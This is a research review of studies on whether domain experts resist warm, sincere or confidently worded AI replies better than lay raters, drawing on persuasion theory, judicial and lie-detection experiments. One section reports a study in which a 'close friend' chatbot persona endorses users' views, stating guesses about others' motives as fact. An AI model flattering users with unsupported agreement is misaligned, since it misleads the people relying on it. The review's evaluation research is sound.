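# Does domain expertise protect evaluators from warm, sincere or confident AI personas?

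## What the question asks and how protection is measured

Patients decide whether to follow a chatbot's advice, paid raters score replies for developers, and clinicians, lawyers and programmers check AI drafts before anyone uses them. How a reply sounds can affect how people judge its claims. Studies measure how large this effect is and whether people trained in the relevant field resist it better than untrained people.

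Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 members of the public a set of chatbot replies to common complaints. One reply told a person with recurring heartburn to "just ignore it. Heartburn is never dangerous." This is wrong, because persistent heartburn can be a sign of oesophageal disease, and heart trouble can feel much like heartburn. Thirteen of the 115 still thought the advice was accurate. If the chatbot had also opened by saying it was very sorry about the discomfort and glad the person had asked, a patient would have common sense and the tone to judge the reply by, while a physician would also know several conditions that make "never" false.

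The physician here is hypothetical, because Denecke and Gabarron did not recruit clinicians as raters. She would almost certainly give the reply a poor mark, but it is much harder to guess whether the kind opening would still raise that mark a little. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of patients and physicians assessing AI advice on type 2 diabetes, concludes that lay patients have limited means of telling fluent language from valid advice. Its physicians uniformly rejected AI as a clinical authority. But a physician with a low opinion of chatbots in general could still be swayed by a particular reply.

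### Terms

Most of the AI systems in this literature are large language models (LLMs), which generate text in reply to a user's request. The wording of a reply gives the system a persona, or apparent character. This report considers personas that seem warm, sincere or confident.

Persona warmth is friendly, caring or empathetic wording, separate from what the reply asserts or advises. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) produced it by having a chatbot rewrite neutral answers without changing the facts. The rewritten answers opened with a cheerful compliment on the question, used emotional words and emojis, and ended with an offer to keep talking.

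A sincerity cue is wording that suggests the speaker is honest or means well, such as an apology, an admission of a limitation, or a statement of concern. Sincerity cues can also be warm, but a curt admission of error is sincere without being warm.

Confident framing presents a claim as certain or well reasoned, whether or not it is correct. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) created this framing by swapping single words and phrases that linguists call epistemic markers. The hedged versions used "might" and "perhaps", and the confident versions used "definitely" and "without doubt".

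Domain expertise means trained knowledge of the AI output's subject, and a lay rater is someone who judges the output without that training. Feeling familiar with a topic is a poor substitute for training. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated themselves more familiar with a question's topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, and omission errors, where a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt.

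Deference is following AI advice whether or not it is right. It becomes over-reliance when the advice is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from the feeling of trust. Expertise does not protect people who don't use it, as in one of the paper's examples, where a programmer accepts insecure code despite having the expertise to know better.

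### Strictness, discounting and catching errors

Studies often fail to separate three things an expert might do better than a lay rater: score replies more strictly overall, give less weight to tone, and catch errors. In a hypothetical example that separates them, three groups score the same wrong reply out of ten, once in neutral wording and once in warm wording. The cue effect is the change in score when only the tone changes.

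| Raters (invented figures) | Neutral wording | Warm wording | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Experts who discount the tone | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Experts who are only stricter | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Discounting means showing a smaller cue effect than a comparison group. The experts in the second row discount by 0.7 points, which is the lay effect minus their own. Warmth changed the marks of the experts in the third row by exactly as much as it changed the lay raters' marks, so these experts don't discount. But they give much lower marks than lay raters, so in a study that showed everyone only the warm version, they would appear harder to fool (4.0 against 6.5).

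If a clinic sends out any reply that scores 5 or more, both groups of experts block this one in either wording, so strictness is enough when the error is obvious to anyone with training. Discounting starts to matter when an expert's score is close to the cutoff. For example, both groups might score a reply with a subtler mistake at 4.0 in neutral wording. If warmth adds the same amounts as before, the discounting experts give the warm version 4.8 and block it, while the merely strict experts give it 5.5 and let it through.

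The result can also depend on whether the effect of warmth is measured in points or as a percentage. Warmth raised the lay score by 1.5 points (from 5.0 to 6.5) and the discounting experts' score by 0.8 points (from 2.5 to 3.3), which are increases of 30 and 32 per cent. These experts therefore discount the tone only when the effect is measured in points. A rating scale provides no basis for preferring either measure, so there is reason to also record decisions, such as whether the reader accepted the advice.

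Medical research shows a similar split between attitude and behaviour. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, includes 34 studies that examined expertise. Of the five that measured attitudes, four found that experts trusted the AI less or thought it less helpful than non-experts did. The ten that measured clinicians' behaviour had mixed results. The studies also defined expertise differently, for example by years of experience or level of training.

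### An experiment that would answer the question directly

A direct test would vary tone, correctness and the rater's expertise independently, using questions from inside and outside each expert's field. For example, researchers could take a set of cardiology questions and a set of contract law questions, and write one correct reply and one with a planted error for each question. They would then rewrite each reply in neutral, warm, sincere and confident versions that make the same claims. Cardiologists, contract lawyers and people with neither training would each judge a random selection from both sets, scoring the replies, flagging errors and deciding whether to act on the advice.

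Each profession then serves as a comparison group for the other. If cardiologists discount tone on heart questions but respond to it like everyone else on contracts, their knowledge of the subject is protecting them. If they discount it on both, the cause is more likely a general habit of scepticism or traits common among people who become cardiologists. If tone sways them as much as it sways lay raters on both sets, their expertise makes them stricter and perhaps better at detecting errors, but no more resistant to tone. The comparison also needs the correct replies, because a rater who distrusts anything friendly will reject good advice along with bad.

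This design still has two difficulties. First, confident framing is hard to separate from content. "This is definitely reflux" claims more than "this may be reflux", so a physician who penalizes the first more heavily may be responding to the stronger claim rather than to the confident tone. Second, the design needs a large sample, which is expensive to recruit when the participants are clinicians or lawyers. With equal groups, the difference between two cue effects has twice the standard error of a single cue effect estimated from the same total number of people, so equal precision takes four times as many participants.

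Existing experiments supply parts of the design. Park and colleagues assigned tone independently of errors in the reasoning, and Yazan and colleagues crossed warmth with right and wrong answers, but neither study compared domain experts with lay people. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied confident wording and the amount of detail for 304 lay users but kept the AI correct on every factual item, so their results cannot show whether tone makes people more likely to accept errors.

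Most other studies do not vary the AI's tone. Those with professionals usually vary only whether the AI is right, as in dermatology experiments. Another common design varies the stated source. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, for example, measures the effect of the label by comparing advice attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 experiments and other user studies on trust published between 2023 and mid-2025. Twenty dealt with explanations, five with humanlike features and three with expressed confidence. None of the review's nine categories is sincerity. In clinical research, *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but notes that the studies it found did not test this directly.

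### Sensitivity, specificity and agreement

When a person checks AI output, sensitivity is the share of flawed replies they flag, and specificity is the share of sound replies they let pass. Either figure alone can mislead, since someone who flags every reply has perfect sensitivity but hasn't distinguished flawed replies from sound ones.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, show why both are necessary. They gave high-school graduates AI answers to hard science problems, half of them wrong, with different kinds of explanation. One group saw the model's long written reasoning and another saw arguments for and against the answer. Both groups judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly. The first group accepted 76 per cent of the right answers and, working back from the published figures, rejected about 45 per cent of the wrong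 ones. The second group accepted 68 per cent of the right answers and rejected 53 per cent of the wrong ones. (Palod and colleagues count "the AI is correct" as the positive case, so what they call recall is specificity in the sense used here.) With 25 people per group the exact numbers are rough, but they show clearly enough that the long reasoning made people accept the AI's answers more often.

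Studies that compare groups of raters also report how far the raters agree. For judgments in categories, such as safe or unsafe, the usual statistic is kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If two raters each call 80 per cent of replies safe, they will agree on 68 per cent of replies by luck (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84 per cent, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three annotators per language how certain various AI phrases sounded and obtained kappas from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English, so people do not fully agree even on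 what counts as confident wording.

For numerical scores, the corresponding statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. One version counts a rater's consistent harshness as disagreement and another ignores it, so readers need to know which version a study used. Neither statistic detects a shared bias. If warmth raises every rater's score by the same amount, agreement stays high even though all the scores are inflated.

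### Evidence that confident wording sways lay people

Protection is only worth measuring if there is an effect to protect against. The clearest recent evidence that confident wording has an effect comes from Park and colleagues. They showed 800 online workers one moral scenario each, with an image, an AI verdict and the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was error-free, and some had a missing step, a contradiction or a fabricated detail. Participants reported an error in 50.4 per cent of cases when the wording was hedged, 47.0 per cent when it was neutral and 40.5 per cent when it was confident. Their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust in the system hardly changed.

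These averages appear to include the error-free reasoning, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. However, the effect was strongest where a step was missing, the kind of error people found hardest to spot. Because trust ratings stayed flat, a study that relied on self-reported trust alone would have missed this effect. Of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 24 measured trust only that way.

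Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions, each with the opening words of an AI answer, and asked whether they would rely on that answer or look it up. Participants chose to rely on strongly worded openings about 65 per cent of the time. They never saw whether the answer was right, so the study estimated over-reliance by multiplying this rate by how often models are wrong when they sound sure. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in English, the estimate is roughly 7 per cent.

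A model can sound sure just by stating something plainly. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, and most errors are stated plainly. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 per cent of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge, and only 2.1 per cent were assertive. Adding hedges to exactly the wrong turns cut acceptance of them from 59 to 34 per cent in one experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026). But the researchers had to know in advance which turns were wrong, and hedges based on the system's own uncertainty produced no significant change.

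Wu and colleagues found that detailed replies in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most, while highly confident ones reversed fewer opinions. Denecke and Gabarron found little effect of tone, and their participants tended to rate the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative. Of the 115 participants, 41 accepted a wrong, tentatively worded reply about a headache with visual disturbance, three times as many as accepted the blunt one about heartburn. But tone and accuracy did not vary independently across the 15 replies, so the study is weak evidence that tone is harmless.

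The evidence is weaker for warmth. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues with 199 participants, the warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (p = .030). It raised agreement with correct answers by nearly as much, though this effect fell just short of statistical significance, and it had no significant effect on how often people got the question right. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong, which does harm only when it is wrong.

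## Theory and older experiments with human speakers

Two main versions of a psychological theory that predates chatbots, Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, explain why some listeners care less than others about how a speaker comes across. Both are dual-process theories, in which people can form an opinion in two ways. People who are able and motivated to think about an issue weigh the arguments, while those who lack either ability or motivation rely on surface cues, such as whether the speaker seems credible or likable. Knowing the subject is a large part of ability, so these theories suggest that a physician reading a chatbot's advice on heartburn would judge the advice itself and pay less attention to how kindly it was worded.

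### Knowledge and surface cues

Early experiments varied people's motivation. Chaiken (1980) compared people who were highly involved in an issue with people who were not. Involved people changed their opinions more after six arguments than after fewer, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Uninvolved people were influenced by likability but not by the number of arguments. In a second experiment, one argument from a likable speaker persuaded uninvolved people more than five arguments from an unlikable one. Likability is close to persona warmth, so these results suggest that an expert who doesn't much care about the task could be as open to warmth as anyone.

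Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, studied how knowledge affects persuasion. They gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list facts about preserving the environment and another two to list things they had done about it. A week or two later, each student read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation. Some students read strong arguments, with evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and others read weak ones, with support such as the opinions of a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company. The arguments also came in short and long versions, and the long ones used about twice as many words to give essentially the same information, so length served as the surface cue.

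On a 15-point opinion scale, the long version moved the least knowledgeable third of the students about 1.5 points further than the short one. For the most knowledgeable third, the difference was about 0.1 points. Strong arguments moved the knowledgeable students about 1.1 points further than weak ones, but argument strength made no reliable difference to the least knowledgeable.

Dual-process theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence for the pattern is weak. A significant effect in one group and none in another does not establish that the groups differ, and the direct test of that difference was not significant (p < .17, or p < .10 for a steady trend across the three levels of knowledge). Each combination of conditions had only 8 to 14 students. Wood and colleagues also measured knowledge rather than assigning it, so the students who listed more may simply have cared more about the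 environment.

Knowledge showed no sign of helping when the students rated the speaker. They rated the graduate student as more expert when his arguments were long (p = .05). In the raw averages, length raised this rating by about 2.2 points among the most knowledgeable students and not at all among the least knowledgeable, though the analysis found no reliable difference between the groups. Longer arguments may therefore have made knowledgeable readers think more highly of the speaker without persuading them more. If the same happens with AI, a study that asks experts to rate a chatbot could find an effect of such cues even if the cues don't change the experts' decisions.

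### The same cue with different prior evidence

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division of persuasion into two processes. They argue that a speaker's manner and arguments are both evidence, and that people reason from each in the same way. If they are right, tone may influence experts as much as it influences anyone else, and experts may resist bad advice only because they know other things that count against it.

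A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that fluent explanations accompany true claims three times as often as false ones. By Bayes' rule, a reader who relies on this should triple the odds that a claim is true on seeing a fluent explanation for it:

odds after = 3 × odds before

| Reader | Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
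| Lay reader with no opinion | 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 |
| Expert whose own reading suggests the claim is false | 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% | 15 |
| Expert who is unsure | 45% | 9 to 11 | 27 to 11 | 71% | 26 |

All three readers give fluency the same weight. The expert who started at 10 per cent still thinks the claim is probably false. Her belief rose by only 15 percentage points, so a researcher who measured the cue effect in points would conclude that she discounts fluency. The expert who started at 45 per cent ends up believing the claim, and fluency moved her slightly more than it moved the lay reader. If this expert had discounted fluency, say by multiplying the odds by 1.5, she would have ended at 55 per cent.

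The effect in percentage points is largest for someone who starts at about 37 per cent, leaning against the claim without being sure. If readers accept any claim they think is more likely true than not, fluency changes the decision of everyone who starts between 25 and 50 per cent.

An expert has good reason to give fluency less weight than a lay reader. If fluency is correlated with truth because people who know a subject tend to explain it well, then an expert who has checked an explanation step by step already has most of the evidence its fluency could provide. Tripling the odds that the explanation is true because it is also fluent would count the same evidence twice. And if a chatbot explains false claims as fluently as true ones, its fluency isn't evidence of truth for anyone.

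Both accounts predict that protection will fail outside the expert's field, where she lacks the knowledge to examine the arguments and has no evidence of her own. More recent experiments test this with AI advice. The accounts differ on hard cases inside the field. If knowledge reduces the weight an expert gives to tone, a cardiologist who thinks a question through should discount tone even if she remains unsure of the answer. If expertise protects her only by giving her more evidence, tone should sway her on hard cases as much as it sways a lay reader who is equally unsure. To test which account is right, researchers have to measure people's confidence before they encounter the tone.

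The 1985 experiment is weak evidence for the first account, because each condition had so few students. Weak arguments left the knowledgeable students near 2.8 on the scale, not far from the average starting opinion of 2.2, so there was little persuasion for length to increase. Strong arguments moved them to about 4.0, but length still made almost no difference. The least knowledgeable students were at 3.6 after the short version of the strong arguments and 4.9 after the long version.

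### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published what became the standard example of professionals fooled by a good performance. They hired an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, called him Dr Fox and gave him an impressive fictitious biography. His lecture, "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", consisted of double talk, contradictions, false logic and irrelevant jokes. As Armstrong (1980) recounts, the actor gave it three times, to a total of 55 social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators, with half an hour set aside for discussion. On a questionnaire afterwards, the audiences described the talk as clear and stimulating, and no one realized that it was nonsense.

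The lecture is weak evidence about expertise. Nobody gave the same talk in a dull voice or without the false biography, so the effect of the actor's manner is unknown, and there was no lay audience for comparison. The topic was also deliberately chosen to be largely outside the professionals' field. According to Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, the hypothesis was that experienced students in a new learning situation might feel they had learned something from a meaningless lecture if the performance was impressive enough. A psychiatrist who knows no game theory can't easily tell a bad account of it from a difficult one. The result fits the prediction that expertise doesn't protect evaluators outside their field, but almost any result with this audience would have fit it too.

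A later experiment with 207 students, whose abstract appears in Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, varied the content of a lecture and how "seductive" its delivery was. Students rated lectures with more content higher when the delivery was dull, but the amount of content did not affect their ratings when the delivery was seductive. However, students who watched the seductive lectures also scored better on a 26-item test, so the high ratings were partly deserved. This makes the result of the original lecture less damning. An engaging manner can help people learn when a lecture has content, and the 55 professionals may have been relying on a rule that usually works.

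### Judges and sympathetic litigants

Judges provide better evidence about expertise than Dr Fox's audience, because researchers can test them on their own subject. Judicial oaths require them to put aside their feelings about the parties. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) tested whether they can, using six experiments with about 1,800 judges from the United States and Canada. Each judge read one version of a short hypothetical case. All versions posed the same legal question, but some described a more sympathetic party than others.

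In the first case, a Peruvian man had pasted a forged US visa into his genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification card. His motive has no bearing on that question. Half of the judges read that he was trying to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant, and the other half read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen from it.

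| Case and ruling | More sympathetic version | Less sympathetic version |
|---|---|---|
| Visa: not forgery | 56% (father) | 40% (cartel killer) |
| Medical marijuana: charges dismissed | 84% (accountant with bone cancer) | 54% (unemployed 19-year-old on probation) |
| Jail strip search, individual suit: plaintiff wins | 84% (student protester) | 50% (armed robber) |
| Jail strip search, class action: plaintiff wins | 65% (student protester) | 51% (armed robber) |
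| Credit card debt: discharged | 52% (trip to help a sick mother) | 32% (spring-break trip) |
| Drugs in a locker: evidence suppressed | 56% (marijuana) | 45% (heroin) |
| Poisoned lake: median punitive damages | $1.0 million (in-state polluter) | $1.5 million (out-of-state polluter) |

The locker result was only marginally significant (p = .08), but the overall pattern is consistent. Specialization and experience gave no dependable protection. In the credit card case, 201 bankruptcy judges, more than half of those sitting in the United States, made a kind of decision they had made hundreds of times. Sympathy still shifted their rulings by 20 percentage points. In the visa case, the gap was 13 points among newly appointed judges and 16 points among experienced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

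In the marijuana case, Canadian judges who specialized in criminal trials dismissed the charges at almost the same rate for both defendants (76 and 74 per cent), while Canadian generalists dismissed them more often for one than for the other (100 and 65 per cent). New York criminal judges had the largest gap of all (81 and 38 per cent), which counts against reading the Canadian result as discounting by specialists. The contrast between the Canadian groups may also be noise, because each had only 15 to 19 judges per version.

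These experiments included no lay people, so they cannot compare experts' discounting with lay people's. Wistrich and colleagues expected jurors would have shown larger gaps. They also concede that the bankruptcy case, their clearest test of specialists on routine work, is flawed because a debtor who travels to nurse her mother may really be less likely to have planned a fraud. The experiments varied facts about a person, not how anyone spoke, so they bear on persona warmth only by analogy.

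Terry Maroney, a law professor who studies judicial emotion, replied to the study in *Why Choose?*. She accepts its central finding that a general feeling of like or dislike can sway rulings that should depend only on the law. But she calls the choice between heart and head a false one, and notes that the experiments reveal little about judicial emotion more broadly.

The effect may be larger in more detailed cases. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges an appeal to decide, varying a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than these characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges affirmed the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 per cent. The judges' written reasons discussed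 precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Experts' explanations are therefore a poor guide to whether tone has influenced them.

Spamann and Klöhn later compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools on the same case in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2023). Sympathy was strongly associated with the judges' decisions and the law was not, while the reverse was true for the students. On this case, the people with less expertise resisted sympathy better. GPT-4 also resisted it better than the judges when researchers gave it a similar case, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). One possible reason is that students learn to apply rules and expect marks for doing so, while experienced judges feel freer to reach the outcome they think is just.

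By contrast, Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an ordinary car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected them. But with only about 30 judges in each group and rulings split evenly, the margin of error on the difference between groups is around 25 percentage points. The study could easily have missed effects as large as those Wistrich and colleagues found in the visa and bankruptcy cases.

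The best evidence that legal training protects judges comes from a study of political bias, *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues. It compared 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. On questions outside the law, the judges' views divided along cultural lines much as the public's did. On legal problems, the public's answers still followed their cultural values, but the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. The law students were nearly as biased as the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect professional judgment, but only in decisions that involve legal reasoning. Both theories predict this difference between judgments inside and outside an expert's field.

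Students therefore did better than judges at ignoring sympathy and worse at ignoring politics. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different cases and students, but it suggests that resistance to one irrelevant influence may not carry over to another. A judge who can set her politics aside when reading a statute may still respond to a likable defendant, and perhaps to a likable chatbot. The review *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that in most experiments lay people behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks, so results from lay people can't replace tests on judges.

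The evidence from judges on hard cases favours the account in which experts simply have more evidence. Wistrich and colleagues found sympathy effects in cases where the law was evenly balanced or the legal test was vague. They expect that few judges would defy clear law for a party they liked, but they didn't test any clear cases, so the contrast between easy and hard cases remains an inference. The political study is the main evidence against this account, because the judges' training seems to have stopped an irrelevant influence from affecting their decisions at all.

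### Professionals as lie detectors

Sincerity cues differ from warmth because the reader has to decide whether the speaker means what they say. Police officers, judges and job interviewers make this judgment as part of their work. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. On average they got 54 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognized 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

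In 19 of the studies, experts and non-experts judged the same statements, which gave 20 comparisons. Non-experts were more accurate by an average of 0.025 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.105 in their favour to 0.055 in favour of the experts. Any advantage for experts on such tasks is therefore likely to be tiny. Another meta-analysis from 2006, by Aamodt and Custer, covered 108 studies and 16,537 people. It found average accuracy of 55.5 per cent for professionals and 54.2 per cent for lay people, which was not a significant difference. Judges with more experience or more confidence were no more accurate. The two meta-analyses cover much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

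Experts may be more suspicious than non-experts. Across the whole literature, they accepted 52 per cent of statements as true, compared with 56 per cent for non-experts. The two groups were equally accurate once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences between the studies, so these experts resemble the merely strict experts in the previous section's invented example. The difference in suspicion is also uncertain, because it was smaller and not significant in the studies where both groups judged the same statements.

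Critics of this research, including the psychologist Paul Ekman, reply that laboratory lies are trivial. They argue that a student who lies for an experiment has little to fear, whereas a suspect in an interrogation may give himself away, so a detective's experience might help there. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, Bond and DePaulo found that lies were somewhat easier to detect when speakers were more motivated (0.17 standard deviations). They found no such advantage when they compared studies with motivated speakers to studies without them. Motivated speakers did look less honest, whether or not they were lying. On silent video, observers believed 47 per cent of their statements, compared with 54 per cent for unmotivated speakers.

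Researchers have also studied murderers' lies, lies that could harm children and deception during criminal interrogations. Detection rates for high-stakes lies stayed within a few percentage points of 50 per cent. Low stakes in other experiments therefore explain little of people's poor performance, although few studies have compared experts with lay people on serious lies.

Practice might fail to improve lie detection because people look for the wrong signs or because there are few reliable signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests both explanations in four further meta-analyses. It finds that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (r = .59), so a speaker who sounds capable will also tend to seem honest. If readers judge AI the same way, confident framing could make a chatbot seem sincere as well as correct. The paper also cites earlier evidence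 that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies, which leaves little room for any profession to excel.

In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people judged the person they were talking to as more truthful than onlookers did (by 0.26 standard deviations), but were no better at telling that person's lies from truths. People who read transcripts believed speakers less than people who watched recordings with sound, though the two groups were about equally accurate. A chatbot user both reads text and takes part in the conversation, and these studies don't show which of the two affects trust more.

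Knowledge of a subject offers little help in judging whether a speaker is sincere. A cardiologist learns medicine partly by finding out later whether her diagnoses were right, but nobody tells her which patients or colleagues deceived her. Ekman lists this lack of feedback among the reasons people are bad at detecting lies, and it applies to police officers almost as much as to physicians. When a chatbot writes "I'm sorry, I should have been clearer about the dose", the cardiologist can use her training to check the dose, but not to judge whether the apology is sincere. People who have caught a lie in everyday life rarely say that the liar's behaviour gave it away. More often they found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else.

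## Studies in which experts and lay people rate the same AI replies

Medical training might still help a cardiologist notice what a kindly worded reply tells the patient. In several studies, professionals and lay people rated the same AI replies. The replies usually differed from one another in content as well as tone, so the evidence that experts are stricter is better than the evidence that they discount warmth. The studies also concern medicine and emotional support, where readers expect some warmth. Lawyers and programmers may have less reason to reward warmth in contracts or code.

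### Friendly replies that take the user's side

A persona can change what an AI asserts as well as how it sounds. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented about a problem or asked for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each post once with no persona, once as the writer's close friend and once as the writer's therapist. Two other AI models then scored the replies for nine behaviours, which fell into three groups.

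Soothing means comforting the person, for example by saying that it makes sense to feel frustrated. Reframing means offering another way to see the situation, such as suggesting that someone was rude because of stress. Endorsing means agreeing with the person's view of who is to blame or why others behaved as they did. The scoring guide's example is "They clearly don't respect you," which the AI can't establish from one side of the story.

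Soothing is close to persona warmth, whereas endorsing the user's view changes what the reply asserts. More soothing replies were about as likely to endorse the user's view as less soothing ones (a correlation of .04).

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend persona, change from no persona (standard deviations) | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist persona, change from no persona (standard deviations) | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |
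| Agreement between two trained raters (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay raters' sensitivity | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Lay raters' specificity | 59% | 80% | 86% |

Both personas made the replies more soothing, but the friend persona increased endorsement while the therapist persona reduced it. Friend replies were 13 percentage points more likely than therapist replies to state guesses about people's motives or the future as fact, and 7 points more likely to agree with the user's moral judgment. Friend replies did not reliably use more heated language than therapist replies, so readers couldn't have used it to spot the endorsement.

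Chi and colleagues recruited 94 American adults online to find out what lay people notice. Each read one post with its three replies, marked which of the nine behaviours each reply contained, and scored each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme separately coded 60 of the same replies. Both trained raters found the same type of endorsement in the same reply 30 times. In 18 of those cases (60 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 42 to 75), most lay raters also detected it.

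Lay people nevertheless found all three kinds of reply about equally helpful, with average scores of 2.73 for no persona, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. They identified the persona correctly 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Chi and colleagues conclude that a supportive tone can obscure how far a reply reinforces the user's view, and that developers who rely on user ratings will miss this reinforcement.

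However, the trained raters are an unreliable standard for endorsement. Their kappa was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The average lay score agreed with the average trained score at 0.41, about as well as the two trained raters agreed with each other. Averaging cancels some random error, which raises the lay figure, so individual lay people may still be worse at rating endorsement than individual counsellors. Lay people also missed 12 of the 30 instances that both trained raters spotted, even though those were probably among the clearest.

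Lay raters were no worse at judging whether a reply contained endorsement than at judging the other two behaviours. The average of sensitivity and specificity was about 73 per cent for all three. Lay raters detected 86 per cent of soothing, but also reported it in 41 per cent of the cases where both trained raters saw none. They missed more endorsement, but raised false alarms only 14 per cent of the time. This suggests that they were reluctant to say that a reply endorsed the user's view, rather than unusually bad at recognising it. The misses would still matter to a developer who wants to catch harmful agreement.

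Some of those misses were probably random. The intraclass correlation for a single lay rater's endorsement scores was only 0.08. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With about three lay raters per reply, this gives 0.24 / 1.16, or 0.21. A group verdict this noisy will miss many endorsements even if tone influences no one. To show that warmth hid the endorsements, researchers would have to find that lay people miss more of them in more soothing replies.

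A bigger problem with using this result as evidence that expertise protects people is that the trained raters coded behaviours but did not score helpfulness. Coding tests whether raters can identify a behaviour, but not whether they resist its appeal. A counsellor might correctly label "They clearly don't respect you" as endorsement and still like the reply as much as anyone else. She might even be right to like it, since Chi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can be appropriate when someone has treated the user unfairly.

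The lay scores also show little cue effect that expertise could reduce. Both personas made the replies more soothing, but neither detectably raised their helpfulness scores (p = .66). The personas may have had little room to improve the replies, since each soothing behaviour appeared in at least 80 per cent of them overall.

### Experts and crowdworkers scoring empathy

Experts seem to be stricter than lay people about what counts as empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three communication experts with crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online. Both groups rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They used four published or newly developed rating schemes with 21 components in total, such as whether the reply would make the person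 feel understood. On average, the crowdworkers gave higher scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components.

People wrote all the supportive messages, so the study doesn't test reactions to an AI persona. The crowd's higher scores suggest that it was more lenient, but not that kind wording influenced it more. Even the leniency is a little uncertain, because three of the components describe faults, such as dismissing the other person's emotions, so higher scores on those are less favourable.

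Experts and crowdworkers sometimes disagreed about what kind of response a supporter had given, as well as how good it was. One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions, and another thought it demonstrated understanding. In 48 per cent of the conversations that the experts classed as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way.

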